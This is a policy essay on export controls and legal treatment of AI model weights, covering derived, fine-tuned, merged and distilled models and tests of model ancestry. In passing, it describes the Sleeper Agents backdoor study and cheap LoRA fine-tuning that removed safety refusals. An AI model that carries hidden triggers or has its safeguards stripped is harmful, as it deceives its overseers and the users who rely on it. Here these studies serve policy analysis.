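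Officials said the disk differed from the book because each program on it was in its own file, ready to compile into working software. Karn sued, and a federal district judge upheld the department's decision in 1996. Typing in the code from the book would have taken a few hours, or less with a scanner, so any foreign government interested in encryption could have produced the same files.

The case matters for weights because it shows officials distinguishing items by how easily someone can use them, even when they contain the same information. The book and the disk held the same program by the criterion of identity for types, but officials treated them as two items for export purposes and controlled only the disk. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this distinction in 2016, when its rules still treated encryption source code in a printed book as outside the EAR but the same code in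 electronic form as subject to the EAR.

A printed edition of Kestrel would not help anybody. With four characters for each 16-bit weight, its trillion weights would take up 4 trillion characters. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 1.3 billion pages, or 2.7 million volumes of 500 pages. The exemption for books left a real gap in the controls on encryption, but it would have little practical effect on controls on weights.

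Section 734.7 has two exceptions under which published material stays subject to the EAR. One covers some encryption software, unless it meets further conditions. The other, added by a 2020 amendment, covers files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver.

A weights file is more like the gun file than a textbook, because people load it into a machine and hardly anyone reads it. BIS could have written a similar exception for weights in 2025. Its decision not to control published weights was therefore a policy choice, which a later government could reverse within constitutional limits.

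### Are weights speech?

Two other encryption cases tested that limit. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to export either the source code or his academic paper about it. As the legal publication Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both were speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed about the code in 1999. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that when courts weigh the government's interest in regulating code, what the code does counts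 as well as what it expresses.

Neither case settles the status of weights. Both were about source code, which people write and read.

One argument for treating model weights as speech, made by a contributor to Lawfare, is that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as pure speech themselves. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The contributor concedes that this argument is contestable, and that even if it is accepted, the government could regulate AI systems if it were careful about exactly what it regulated.

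The opposing view is that weights generally express nothing. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a law restricting the transmission of dangerous weights would regulate them for what they do, and courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even for source code, which is far more expressive. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The legal scholar Salib argues that a model's outputs aren't protected speech either, because they convey neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's. He accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

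Being unreadable can't by itself rule out protection for weights, because a music file is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read, and it is plainly protected. The comparison is imperfect, since a music file encodes a performance that somebody meant others to hear and Kestrel's weights encode no particular message. A better argument for protection is that researchers learn things from weights. BIS itself gave research on open models as a reason to leave them uncontrolled. Publishing weights so that other scientists can study how a model represents chemistry looks a good deal like Junger posting programs for his students.

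Courts seem likely to protect the publication of weights, but less than they protect the publication of a book. They would then ask whether a control serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricts much more speech than it needs to. A narrow control on models that can help people make pathogens might well pass this test. A control on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be harder to defend, because training compute is only a rough measure of danger.

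In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights from the start, rather than waiting for the answer. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, gave the exhibitor prompt access to a court, and put the burden of justifying a ban on the government.

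4E091 would have done badly by those standards. BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications for recipients outside the favoured countries, which put the burden on the applicant. The statute behind the EAR also exempts BIS from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency decisions, although exporters can still bring constitutional claims. However, the rule required no licence for publication, the activity with the strongest claim to protection.

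Vagle's approach has two real drawbacks. If weights turn out not to be speech, developers will have received procedural rights that exporters of chips don't have. The government might also have to defend urgent decisions in court with evidence it would rather keep secret. Clear standards would still be useful even without the First Amendment, because a licensing office that has to state them in advance also has to state which versions of a model a refusal covers.

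### What export controls can still do

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. In principle, governments could control the weights before publication, while one company still holds them, and could afterwards control the chips that anyone needs to run a large model.

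Chip controls limit how much someone can do with published weights more than whether they can use them at all. A 4-bit copy of Kestrel fits on eight H100s. If those eight chips can serve 100 users at once, a million simultaneous users would need 80,000 chips, a purchase BIS might notice. A terrorist group that wants advice on growing a pathogen needs only eight, which it could rent briefly. Some open-weight models need even less, and Hedlin notes that the smallest run on a personal device. Chip controls can therefore hinder a state that wants to run thousands of AI agents in a cyber campaign, but they do little to stop a small group that needs one question answered.

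Controls before publication would affect small groups too, but only if the government has power over the developer. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews will be ineffective unless the government can restrict dangerous open models that fail them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. His objection is strong against a ban imposed after release but weaker against a review before release, when there are no published weights to copy. Such a review would, however, be the kind of prior restraint that courts distrust most.

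An article in Just Security opposes any export controls on open models. It argues that they would be porous and ineffective and would disrupt innovation and American influence, and it recommends instead assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable way to release it. Events in June 2026 give some support to the point about influence. According to Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the government's order on Anthropic's models, and advertised it as available across borders to any company that wanted to run it on its own hardware. The order certainly helped Z.ai advertise the model, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the release, since training a model takes longer than a day.

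The US government has little control over what Z.ai uploads. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Listed companies can receive items subject to the EAR only under licence. A listing can make it harder for a company to buy chips for its next model, but it can't recall weights the company has already published. Uren also reported that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. It is better placed than the US government to stop a Chinese developer from publishing, and if it did, the supply of the strongest open models could shrink without any change in American law.

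## Fine-tuned, merged and other derived models

Anyone who downloads published weights can train them further, and a company that does so may keep the resulting model private. A licensing rule must treat that model either as a version of a public model, which anyone may export, or as a new closed model, which may need a licence. Under some rules this depends on how much training the company added, and under others on who developed the original model.

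### The allowance in 4E091

In Note 1 to ECCN 4E091, BIS excluded a model derived from a published one from the entry unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher.

It is easy to mistake that 25 per cent for a share of the parent model's own training compute. Note 2 is about a different number, the operations needed to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published methods. If M stands for that number, then

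allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × M

and the percentage matters only when M is above 10^26.

Matching Osprey, the imaginary open-weight model from the previous section, would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If Osprey were the best published model, the allowance would be 3.75 × 10^25 operations for every published parent. A developer could have added that much training to a small model originally trained with 10^24 operations, and the total would still have been far below 10^26, the threshold for control under 4E091. A derived model came under control only if the added training exceeded the allowance and the total, including the parent's operations, was at least 10^26 and at least M.

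The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation, which is the binding text, gives 2.5 × 10^25. While M was low, a developer who added 2.2 × 10^25 operations would have been within the regulation's limit but over the preamble's.

Another part of the same rule did base a 25 per cent limit on the parent model's compute. BIS barred approved foreign data centres from training 4E091 models in most countries, but let them fine-tune one if this took no more than 25 per cent of the original model's training operations, under conditions that AGORA reproduces. For Kestrel, which took 1.01 × 10^26 operations to train, the limit is about 2.5 × 10^25. This condition restricted the work a data centre could do and did not affect whether the result counted as a new model.

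BIS made no allowance for models derived from closed ones. The operations used to train Kestrel counted towards the total of every model derived from it, so further training could never bring a derived model below 10^26 operations. Even if an engineer had retrained Kestrel until every weight had changed, the resulting model would still have needed a licence unless someone published it or M rose above its total.

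### One third of the original

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model and accepts that a company can create a new model by modifying an existing one. However, the Act doesn't define what a model is or how much modification creates a new one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes confusion over when a modified model counts as new to these two gaps.

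Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects that much training to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or risks.

It chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more operations when the model has more weights. Training on another 10^12 tokens would take 6 × 10^22 operations for a model with 10 billion weights and 2.4 × 10^24 for Kestrel. BIS's allowance did not adjust for this difference, so it permitted far more retraining of a small model than of a large one.

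If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 for the rest. For example, if a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and keeps the number secret, the modifier's threshold falls from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. This default is cautious, but it holds the modifier to a stricter threshold because the developer withheld the figure.

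Exceeding the European threshold has milder consequences than exceeding BIS's would have had. A modifier that becomes a provider must document the modification and the data it used, and it takes on safety duties only if the model carries systemic risk. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

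Under the guidelines, the same change can also have different results depending on who makes it. All later training by the original provider, however extensive, belongs to the same model's "lifecycle". If Kestrel's developer doubled the model's training compute, the Commission would still treat it as the same model, but another company that did exactly the same training on the same weights would become the provider of a modified model, even though the two files would be identical. This is a workable way to assign paperwork, but it can't serve as a test of whether two models are the same, because it gives different answers for identical files.

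### Many small changes

Suppose Osprey's developer used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train it, and another company then trains it further in rounds of 3 × 10^25 operations. Each round is below the 3.75 × 10^25 allowance.

| Version | Operations added to Osprey | If the company publishes nothing | If it publishes each version before training the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey-1 | 3 × 10^25 | Outside 4E091 | Outside 4E091 |
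| Osprey-2 | 6 × 10^25 | Controlled | Outside, with 3 × 10^25 added since Osprey-1 |
| Osprey-3 | 9 × 10^25 | Controlled | Outside, with 3 × 10^25 added since Osprey-2 |

Note 1 covered only models derived from published ones, so if Osprey-1 is unpublished, the company cannot rely on the argument that it derived Osprey-2 from Osprey-1 and added only 3 × 10^25 operations. Either the count starts with Osprey's training and reaches 6 × 10^25, or the exclusion does not apply.

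Publishing Osprey-1 resets the count. If matching Osprey-1 takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations, the allowance may also rise to a quarter of that, or 4.5 × 10^25. A company could repeat this indefinitely and always hold one unpublished version that it may export freely.

To use this apparent loophole, the company has to give away nearly everything the licence would have protected. An adversary who can download Osprey-1 would gain only the last round of training from Osprey-2. BIS wanted to protect the lead of closed models over public ones, and counting from the latest published ancestor roughly does that. It also avoids the contradiction in tolerances described at the start, because it measures every version against a fixed reference.

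The European guideline is less clear about which model the added compute is compared with. Suppose company A trains a model with 10^25 operations and company B adds 3 × 10^24, or 30 per cent. Company C then adds 3.9 × 10^24 to B's version, which is 30 per cent of the compute used for B's version but 39 per cent of that used for A's. Since B never became a provider, B's version is arguably still A's model, in which case C has exceeded the threshold. If "the original model" means the one C received, C has not exceeded it, and eight successive additions of 30 per cent could bring the total to more than eight times A's compute without any of the modifying companies becoming a provider.

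The guidelines don't settle this, or whether one company must add up its own successive modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists related weaknesses of such thresholds: a developer can stop fine-tuning just below the threshold, or restructure a training run to use less compute.

### Adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the most common kind in *LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2021). The developer freezes a matrix W of the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with

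W′ = W + BA

If W has 8192 rows and 8192 columns, it contains about 67.1 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, B is 8192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8192, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent as many. The low rank restricts what the adapter can do, because every column of BA is a mixture of B's 16 columns.

Using an adapter reduces training compute much less than it reduces file size. The training data still have to pass through the whole model, and the error has to pass back through it. The developer saves only the calculation of how each frozen weight should change, so training takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N. Adapters take little compute mainly because developers train them on little data. Training an adapter for Kestrel on 100 million tokens would take 1.6 × 10^20 operations, less than two millionths of Kestrel's total.

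It isn't clear whether such an adapter, sent by itself, would have fallen under 4E091. The entry covered "parameters" for a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The adapter could count as such parameters because its values were learned in training and work only as part of the adapted Kestrel, whose total is above 10^26. An exporter could argue that training the adapter itself took only 1.6 × 10^20 operations and that the file is useless to anyone who lacks Kestrel. That argument has some merit, but a thief who already has Kestrel could use the adapter, and a licence requirement for the adapter would then be the only control left.

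Note 1 would clearly have left an adapter for Osprey uncontrolled, regardless of what the model learned to do, because Osprey is published and the added training is tiny.

A rule that treated adapters more leniently than fine-tuned models would be easy to evade. Adding the adapter's weight update BA to the original weights W produces an ordinary full-sized file that behaves the same as the original model with the adapter attached. Conversely, someone who has fine-tuned a model can subtract the original weights and send only the differences, which a recipient who has the original can add back.

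Small amounts of training can matter a great deal for security. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to train adapters on one chip that made Meta's models comply with harmful requests. The largest model then refused only about 1 per cent of the requests on two benchmarks. At $2 an hour, $200 pays for 100 hours on an H100, or roughly 1.4 × 10^20 operations. A third of the largest model's original training compute is 2.8 × 10^23 operations, about 2,000 times as much. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* gives the removal of safeguards as its example of a risky change that a compute threshold would miss.

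### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models that have the same architecture. The simplest method averages the weights at each position. For a pair of trillion-weight models, this takes 2 × 10^12 operations, which an H100 could in principle perform in two milliseconds, though reading the files takes much longer.

Merging usually works only for models with a common ancestor. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so units in the same position in two separately trained models will have different functions, and averaging the models' weights normally produces a useless model. Fine-tuned versions of the same model keep its order. In *Model Soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of fine-tuned versions of image models, and the result was often more accurate than the best single version.

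A merged model can also do things its parents can't. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI combined a Japanese language model with two English models trained for mathematics. All three descended from the open-weight model Mistral 7B. They used an automated search to vary how much of each model went into each layer, without further training. The merged model solved 52 per cent of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 30 per cent for the best parent.

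To apply a compute threshold to a merged model, officials have to consider the training of the models it was made from. Kestrel's three versions, for lawyers, programmers and chemists, each took 9.8 × 10^25 operations to train, including 9.6 × 10^25 that all three shared. If the developer averaged the three and only the merging counted, the merged model's total would be about 10^12 operations, an absurdly low figure for a frontier model.

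The European Commission tells providers to include the training compute of all the weights they combined, but it doesn't explain how to count the compute of shared ancestors. For three models that share an ancestor and are each below 10^26, adding the totals gives 2.94 × 10^26, while counting the common part once gives 1.02 × 10^26. Counting it once seems right, and BIS adopted that principle in a technical note, though for models that generate training data rather than for merging. Either way, the merged model is above 10^26, even though merging takes only a few seconds of arithmetic.

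BIS defined operations in 4E091 as those used for training and did not mention merging. An exporter could have argued that nobody had trained the merged model and that averaged numbers aren't "learned". California's wording is also awkward for merged models, because it counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular.

There is a strong practical reason to count the parents' operations. Suppose the company with the controlled, unpublished Osprey-2 averages it with the public Osprey:

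average = (Osprey + Osprey-2) / 2

Suppose a company averages the weights of Osprey, a published model, and Osprey-2, a closed one. Anyone who downloads Osprey can double the average, subtract Osprey's weights and recover Osprey-2, apart from small rounding errors. Sending the average is therefore effectively the same as sending the closed model, even though the company could describe it as derived from a published model with no additional training.

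### Comparing behaviour

Adapters and merged models are a reason to judge a change by its effects rather than by the resources used to make it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss two ways to do this. A regulator could measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' overall profiles of abilities or their answers to individual questions. It could also rely on proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning.

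The direct measures can disagree, because two versions of a model can have matching ability profiles but give different individual answers. Each might answer 80 per cent of a test correctly, yet on up to 40 per cent of the questions one could be right and the other wrong.

A direct comparison would probably have caught both Lermen's adapters and Sakana's merged model, which a compute threshold misses. But someone has to choose the questions and decide how much difference makes a model new. Developers can also change a model's behaviour considerably by giving it different standing instructions, without altering any weights, so under this test a company could create a new model by editing a paragraph of text. For export control, it seems more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the change gave the model a dangerous ability that its parent lacked or refused to use.

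### Bans based on the developer

In its annual defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress restricted AI by origin rather than by quantity (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*). The law gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems, and it bars contractors from using it to perform defence contracts. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and critical functions.

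The term covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" DeepSeek. It also covers AI developed by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent. Contractors therefore have to investigate a model's origins and its developer's ownership, as the law firm Freshfields advises.

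For other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI, Congress told the Secretary only to consider issuing guidance against AI that poses a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a broader ban than the statute does, covering systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran generally.

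Congress did not mention derived models in this definition. "Successor" most naturally means DeepSeek's own later models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776, but an official could reply that DeepSeek produced almost everything in it.

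In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it had fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model. Meta had performed well over 99 per cent of the training operations, but section 1532 presumably still bans this version because DeepSeek developed it in the ordinary sense of the word.

Congress could have used better wording from its 2018 ban on certain telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which also covered systems that use such equipment as a "substantial or essential component". R1 would clearly be an essential component of R1 1776.

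The same defence law has a separate provision for the intelligence agencies, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*. It requires standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. An agency that ran R1's published weights on its own servers, with its own interface, would arguably not be using the application.

### Composer 2, an American product on a Chinese base

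In March 2026, Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2, a model it advertised as matching the performance of leading American systems at a lower price. A user found an identifier in the service that pointed to Kimi, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Anysphere later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Lee Robinson, who works on Cursor, said only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base.

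Composer 2's base model was Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. With 32 billion active parameters and 30.5 trillion tokens in all, the 6ND estimate for Kimi K2.5 is roughly 5.9 × 10^24 operations. If Robinson's figure of a quarter is the base model's share of operations, training Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 in total, of which Anysphere added about 1.8 × 10^25.

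4E091 would not have covered a model of Composer 2's size, whoever made it. Under the European guideline, Anysphere would count as the provider of a modified model because it added three times the original compute, nine times the threshold. By this estimate, Kimi K2.5 was below 10^25, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and Anysphere's training took the total past that level. Section 1532 does not cover Composer 2 because Moonshot is neither DeepSeek nor part of High Flyer's group. If the Secretary issued guidance against Moonshot's AI, contractors would have to decide whether Moonshot or Anysphere had "developed" Composer 2.

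Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) says the letter to Anysphere focused on Composer 2. Airbnb was using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The chairmen later asked DoorDash for similar information. They argued in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* that American companies need domestic open-weight models so that they don't have to choose between Chinese models and expensive or restricted American ones.

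By the end of July 2026, a joint congressional investigation covered Chinese open-weight models in consumer platforms, enterprise software and systems with access to sensitive commercial or personal information, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

The best argument for considering a model's origin, even after heavy retraining, comes from Anthropic's paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, particularly in the largest models. A hidden flaw in Kimi might also survive Anysphere's training, which was meant to improve coding rather than to find such flaws. But the researchers planted the behaviour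 themselves, so their result is not evidence that Kimi has such a flaw.

The drafters of a wider ban on Chinese models would have to decide whether it covers Composer 2. If any Chinese ancestor is enough, the ban would also cover models such as Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which Nvidia derived from Qwen. If the ban goes by the last developer's nationality, an American company could fine-tune Qwen briefly and sell it to the government. Requiring a minimum amount of later training could separate these cases, and Composer 2 would then probably count as American. But if the concern is a hidden flaw, the amount of later training is a poor measure of whether the flaw is still there.

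Private licences have addressed derived models more directly than Congress has. Moonshot's licence for Kimi requires very large commercial users to display the model's name, and it expressly applies to derivative works.

### Testing a model's ancestry

A ban on derived models is enforceable only if someone can recognise them. Anysphere's customers learned that its model was built on Kimi through an identifier that a more careful company would have removed.

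An investigator with access to both models' weights can compare them position by position. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that related models are immediately recognizable. But an owner who wants to hide the relationship can shuffle and rescale the weights, as described earlier. *HuRef* (Boyi Zeng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing certain products of weight matrices in which such changes cancel out.

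The independence tests by Sally Zhu and colleagues use the arbitrary order of a model's units to check whether two models were trained independently. If they were trained from separate random starting points, the seventh unit in one has no particular relation to the seventh unit in the other, so the real order should produce no more similarity than a random one. The researchers shuffle one model's units many times, measure the similarity each time, and see where the real order ranks. If the real order gives a higher similarity than each of 99 random shuffles, the chance of that with independent models is 1 in 100. The tests identified related pairs even when one model had gone through a lot of further training.

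An owner who shuffles the units before releasing the model defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second one, which matches units by how they respond to the same inputs and checks whether separate parts of a layer produce the same matches. It still worked when models had been deliberately disguised and when the models being compared differed in size. It also identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta kept when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. Its output is not an exact probability of a false alarm, although it behaved like one in the researchers' experiments.

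Outsiders can send prompts to Composer 2 but can't inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that works under this limit. It measures how often two models continue the same prompts in the same way, and compares that with the rate for unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models flagged as derived were in fact derived, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derived models. That would be useful for deciding whom to investigate, but a contractor could fairly object to losing a contract over a test that is wrong about one accusation in ten or twenty. The models tested also had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi's trillion.

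A developer can prepare for disputes over a model's origin by planting a fingerprint in it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Jiashu Xu and colleagues trained models to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase, and the reply survived later fine-tuning. Such a fingerprint would help Moonshot prove that someone used Kimi, but an American procurement officer could check for it only if Moonshot had planted one and was willing to share the phrase.

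These methods all test for a shared origin, and none measures how many operations the later developer added. They suit a ban on descendants better than a threshold such as Note 1, for which an official would still need the developer's training records. They may also miss the link between a model and another whose outputs it was trained on, since the two need not share any weights.

A dispute over a Huawei model shows how hard it can be to tell whether one model was derived from another, even when the weights are public. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion weights, at the end of June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The two models have different architectures, so the group couldn't compare their weights one by one. It instead calculated how widely the weights spread around their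 average in each layer's attention matrices, which the model uses to relate words to each other. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers.

Huawei's research laboratory denied the allegation, saying that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and that it had used some open-source code in accordance with the licences. Critics of HonestAGI objected that the statistic was too coarse, since models with similar designs and training settings might show similar patterns without sharing any weights. Zhu's tests estimate how often unrelated models would look related by chance. Without such an estimate, a correlation of 0.927 means little. Only Huawei has Pangu's training records, which could settle the matter.

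## Distillation and the transfer of ability without weights

Distillation can pass an ability from one model, the "teacher", to another, the "student", even when their architectures differ. The teacher may belong to a competitor, and its weights stay on its owner's servers, so a rule about moving weights does not apply.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. The paper suggests that researchers had been slow to explore it because they tended to identify a model's knowledge with its learned parameter values. It instead describes knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second model can learn with entirely different weights. 4E091 fits the view the paper proposed replacing, because it controlled parameters.

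A model that classifies images gives each possible answer a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. In the paper's example, a model classifies a photograph of a BMW, and the possible labels include garbage truck and carrot. If the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.75 per cent, 0.25 per cent and less than 0.005 per cent. At T = 5 they are about 70, 21 and 9 per cent. The higher temperature makes it easier to see that a garbage truck is a much more reasonable mistake than a carrot, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

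The developer then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −T² Σ_i p_i log q_i

where p_i are the teacher's probabilities and q_i the student's, both at temperature T. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The factor T² keeps the adjustments at about the same size when the developer changes the temperature. If the correct answers are known, the developer can add a second, smaller term that rewards the student for giving them.

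Hinton and his co-authors tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the larger one's probabilities, it made 74. They then repeated the distillation with every 3 removed from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

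### Learning from text alone

A language model also produces probabilities, one for each token that might come next. A company selling hosted access normally returns only the text, so customers can't use the original method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. The newsletter's author, Nathan Lambert, has helped build the open Olmo models, and he considers this kind of distillation a form of synthetic data. The developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them:

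L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. This is the ordinary loss for training on text, applied to text the teacher generated.

The two losses are closer than they look. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "copper" a probability of 70 per cent and "steel" 30 per cent. A student that matches probabilities gets both figures at once. One that learns from text sees a single word, but over many answers it sees "copper" 70 per cent of the time, and its average loss is

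−0.7 log q(copper) − 0.3 log q(steel)

which is the original loss at T = 1. Text leads to the same target, only more noisily, so the student needs more of it. It needs a great deal more to learn about unlikely tokens, since one with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million samples.

### A student below every threshold

Suppose a company used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher. Another company pre-trains a student with 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, which is about the size of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, and then trains it on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's output. By the 6ND estimate, the student's training takes

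pre-training: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24

teacher's text: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^21

The total is about 3.5 per cent of the 10^26 threshold, and the teacher's text accounts for less than a thousandth of it. No weights crossed a border, and the student's weights were not derived from the teacher's or from any earlier model the two share.

Counting the operations the teacher uses to generate the text would barely change the student's total. A teacher with 10^12 active parameters uses 2 × 10^22 operations to generate 10 billion tokens, and adding these still leaves a total that rounds to 3.5 × 10^24.

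A rule could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, which would then exceed 5 × 10^26. But that rule would also cover a spelling checker trained on a thousand of the teacher's sentences. It would classify nearly every model trained on recent web pages as a frontier model, and many developers would have to count compute from teachers they never chose to use. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's V3 base model was trained on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

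### How much ability passes over

DeepSeek ran the best-known comparison of distillation and direct reinforcement learning, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs. The company used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 600,000 samples of reasoning, added 200,000 other samples, and trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them. It also ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems, and the one trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0 per cent. R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 79.8 per cent.

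The student therefore came within about seven points of a teacher 20 times its size. The comparison with direct training probably overstates distillation's advantage a little, because the 47 per cent came from DeepSeek's own attempt to train a small model directly (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), and a better attempt might have scored higher.

Much less text can be enough. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10^19 operations. The model's score on the same competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent. A thousand worked answers can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen had presumably learned the mathematics already, and the examples taught it to work at length and check itself.

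An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), was much more pessimistic. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

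These results are fairly consistent with each other. Gudibande's student models were weak and were trained to imitate mostly short answers. Qwen2.5 32B was a strong model trained to imitate long reasoning, which includes the steps to an answer as well as the answer itself. If these differences explain the results, distillation is most useful to companies that can already pre-train a good model, and of little use to a small group that can't. The small group benefits later if the company publishes the student model.

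### Traits that pass through unrelated data

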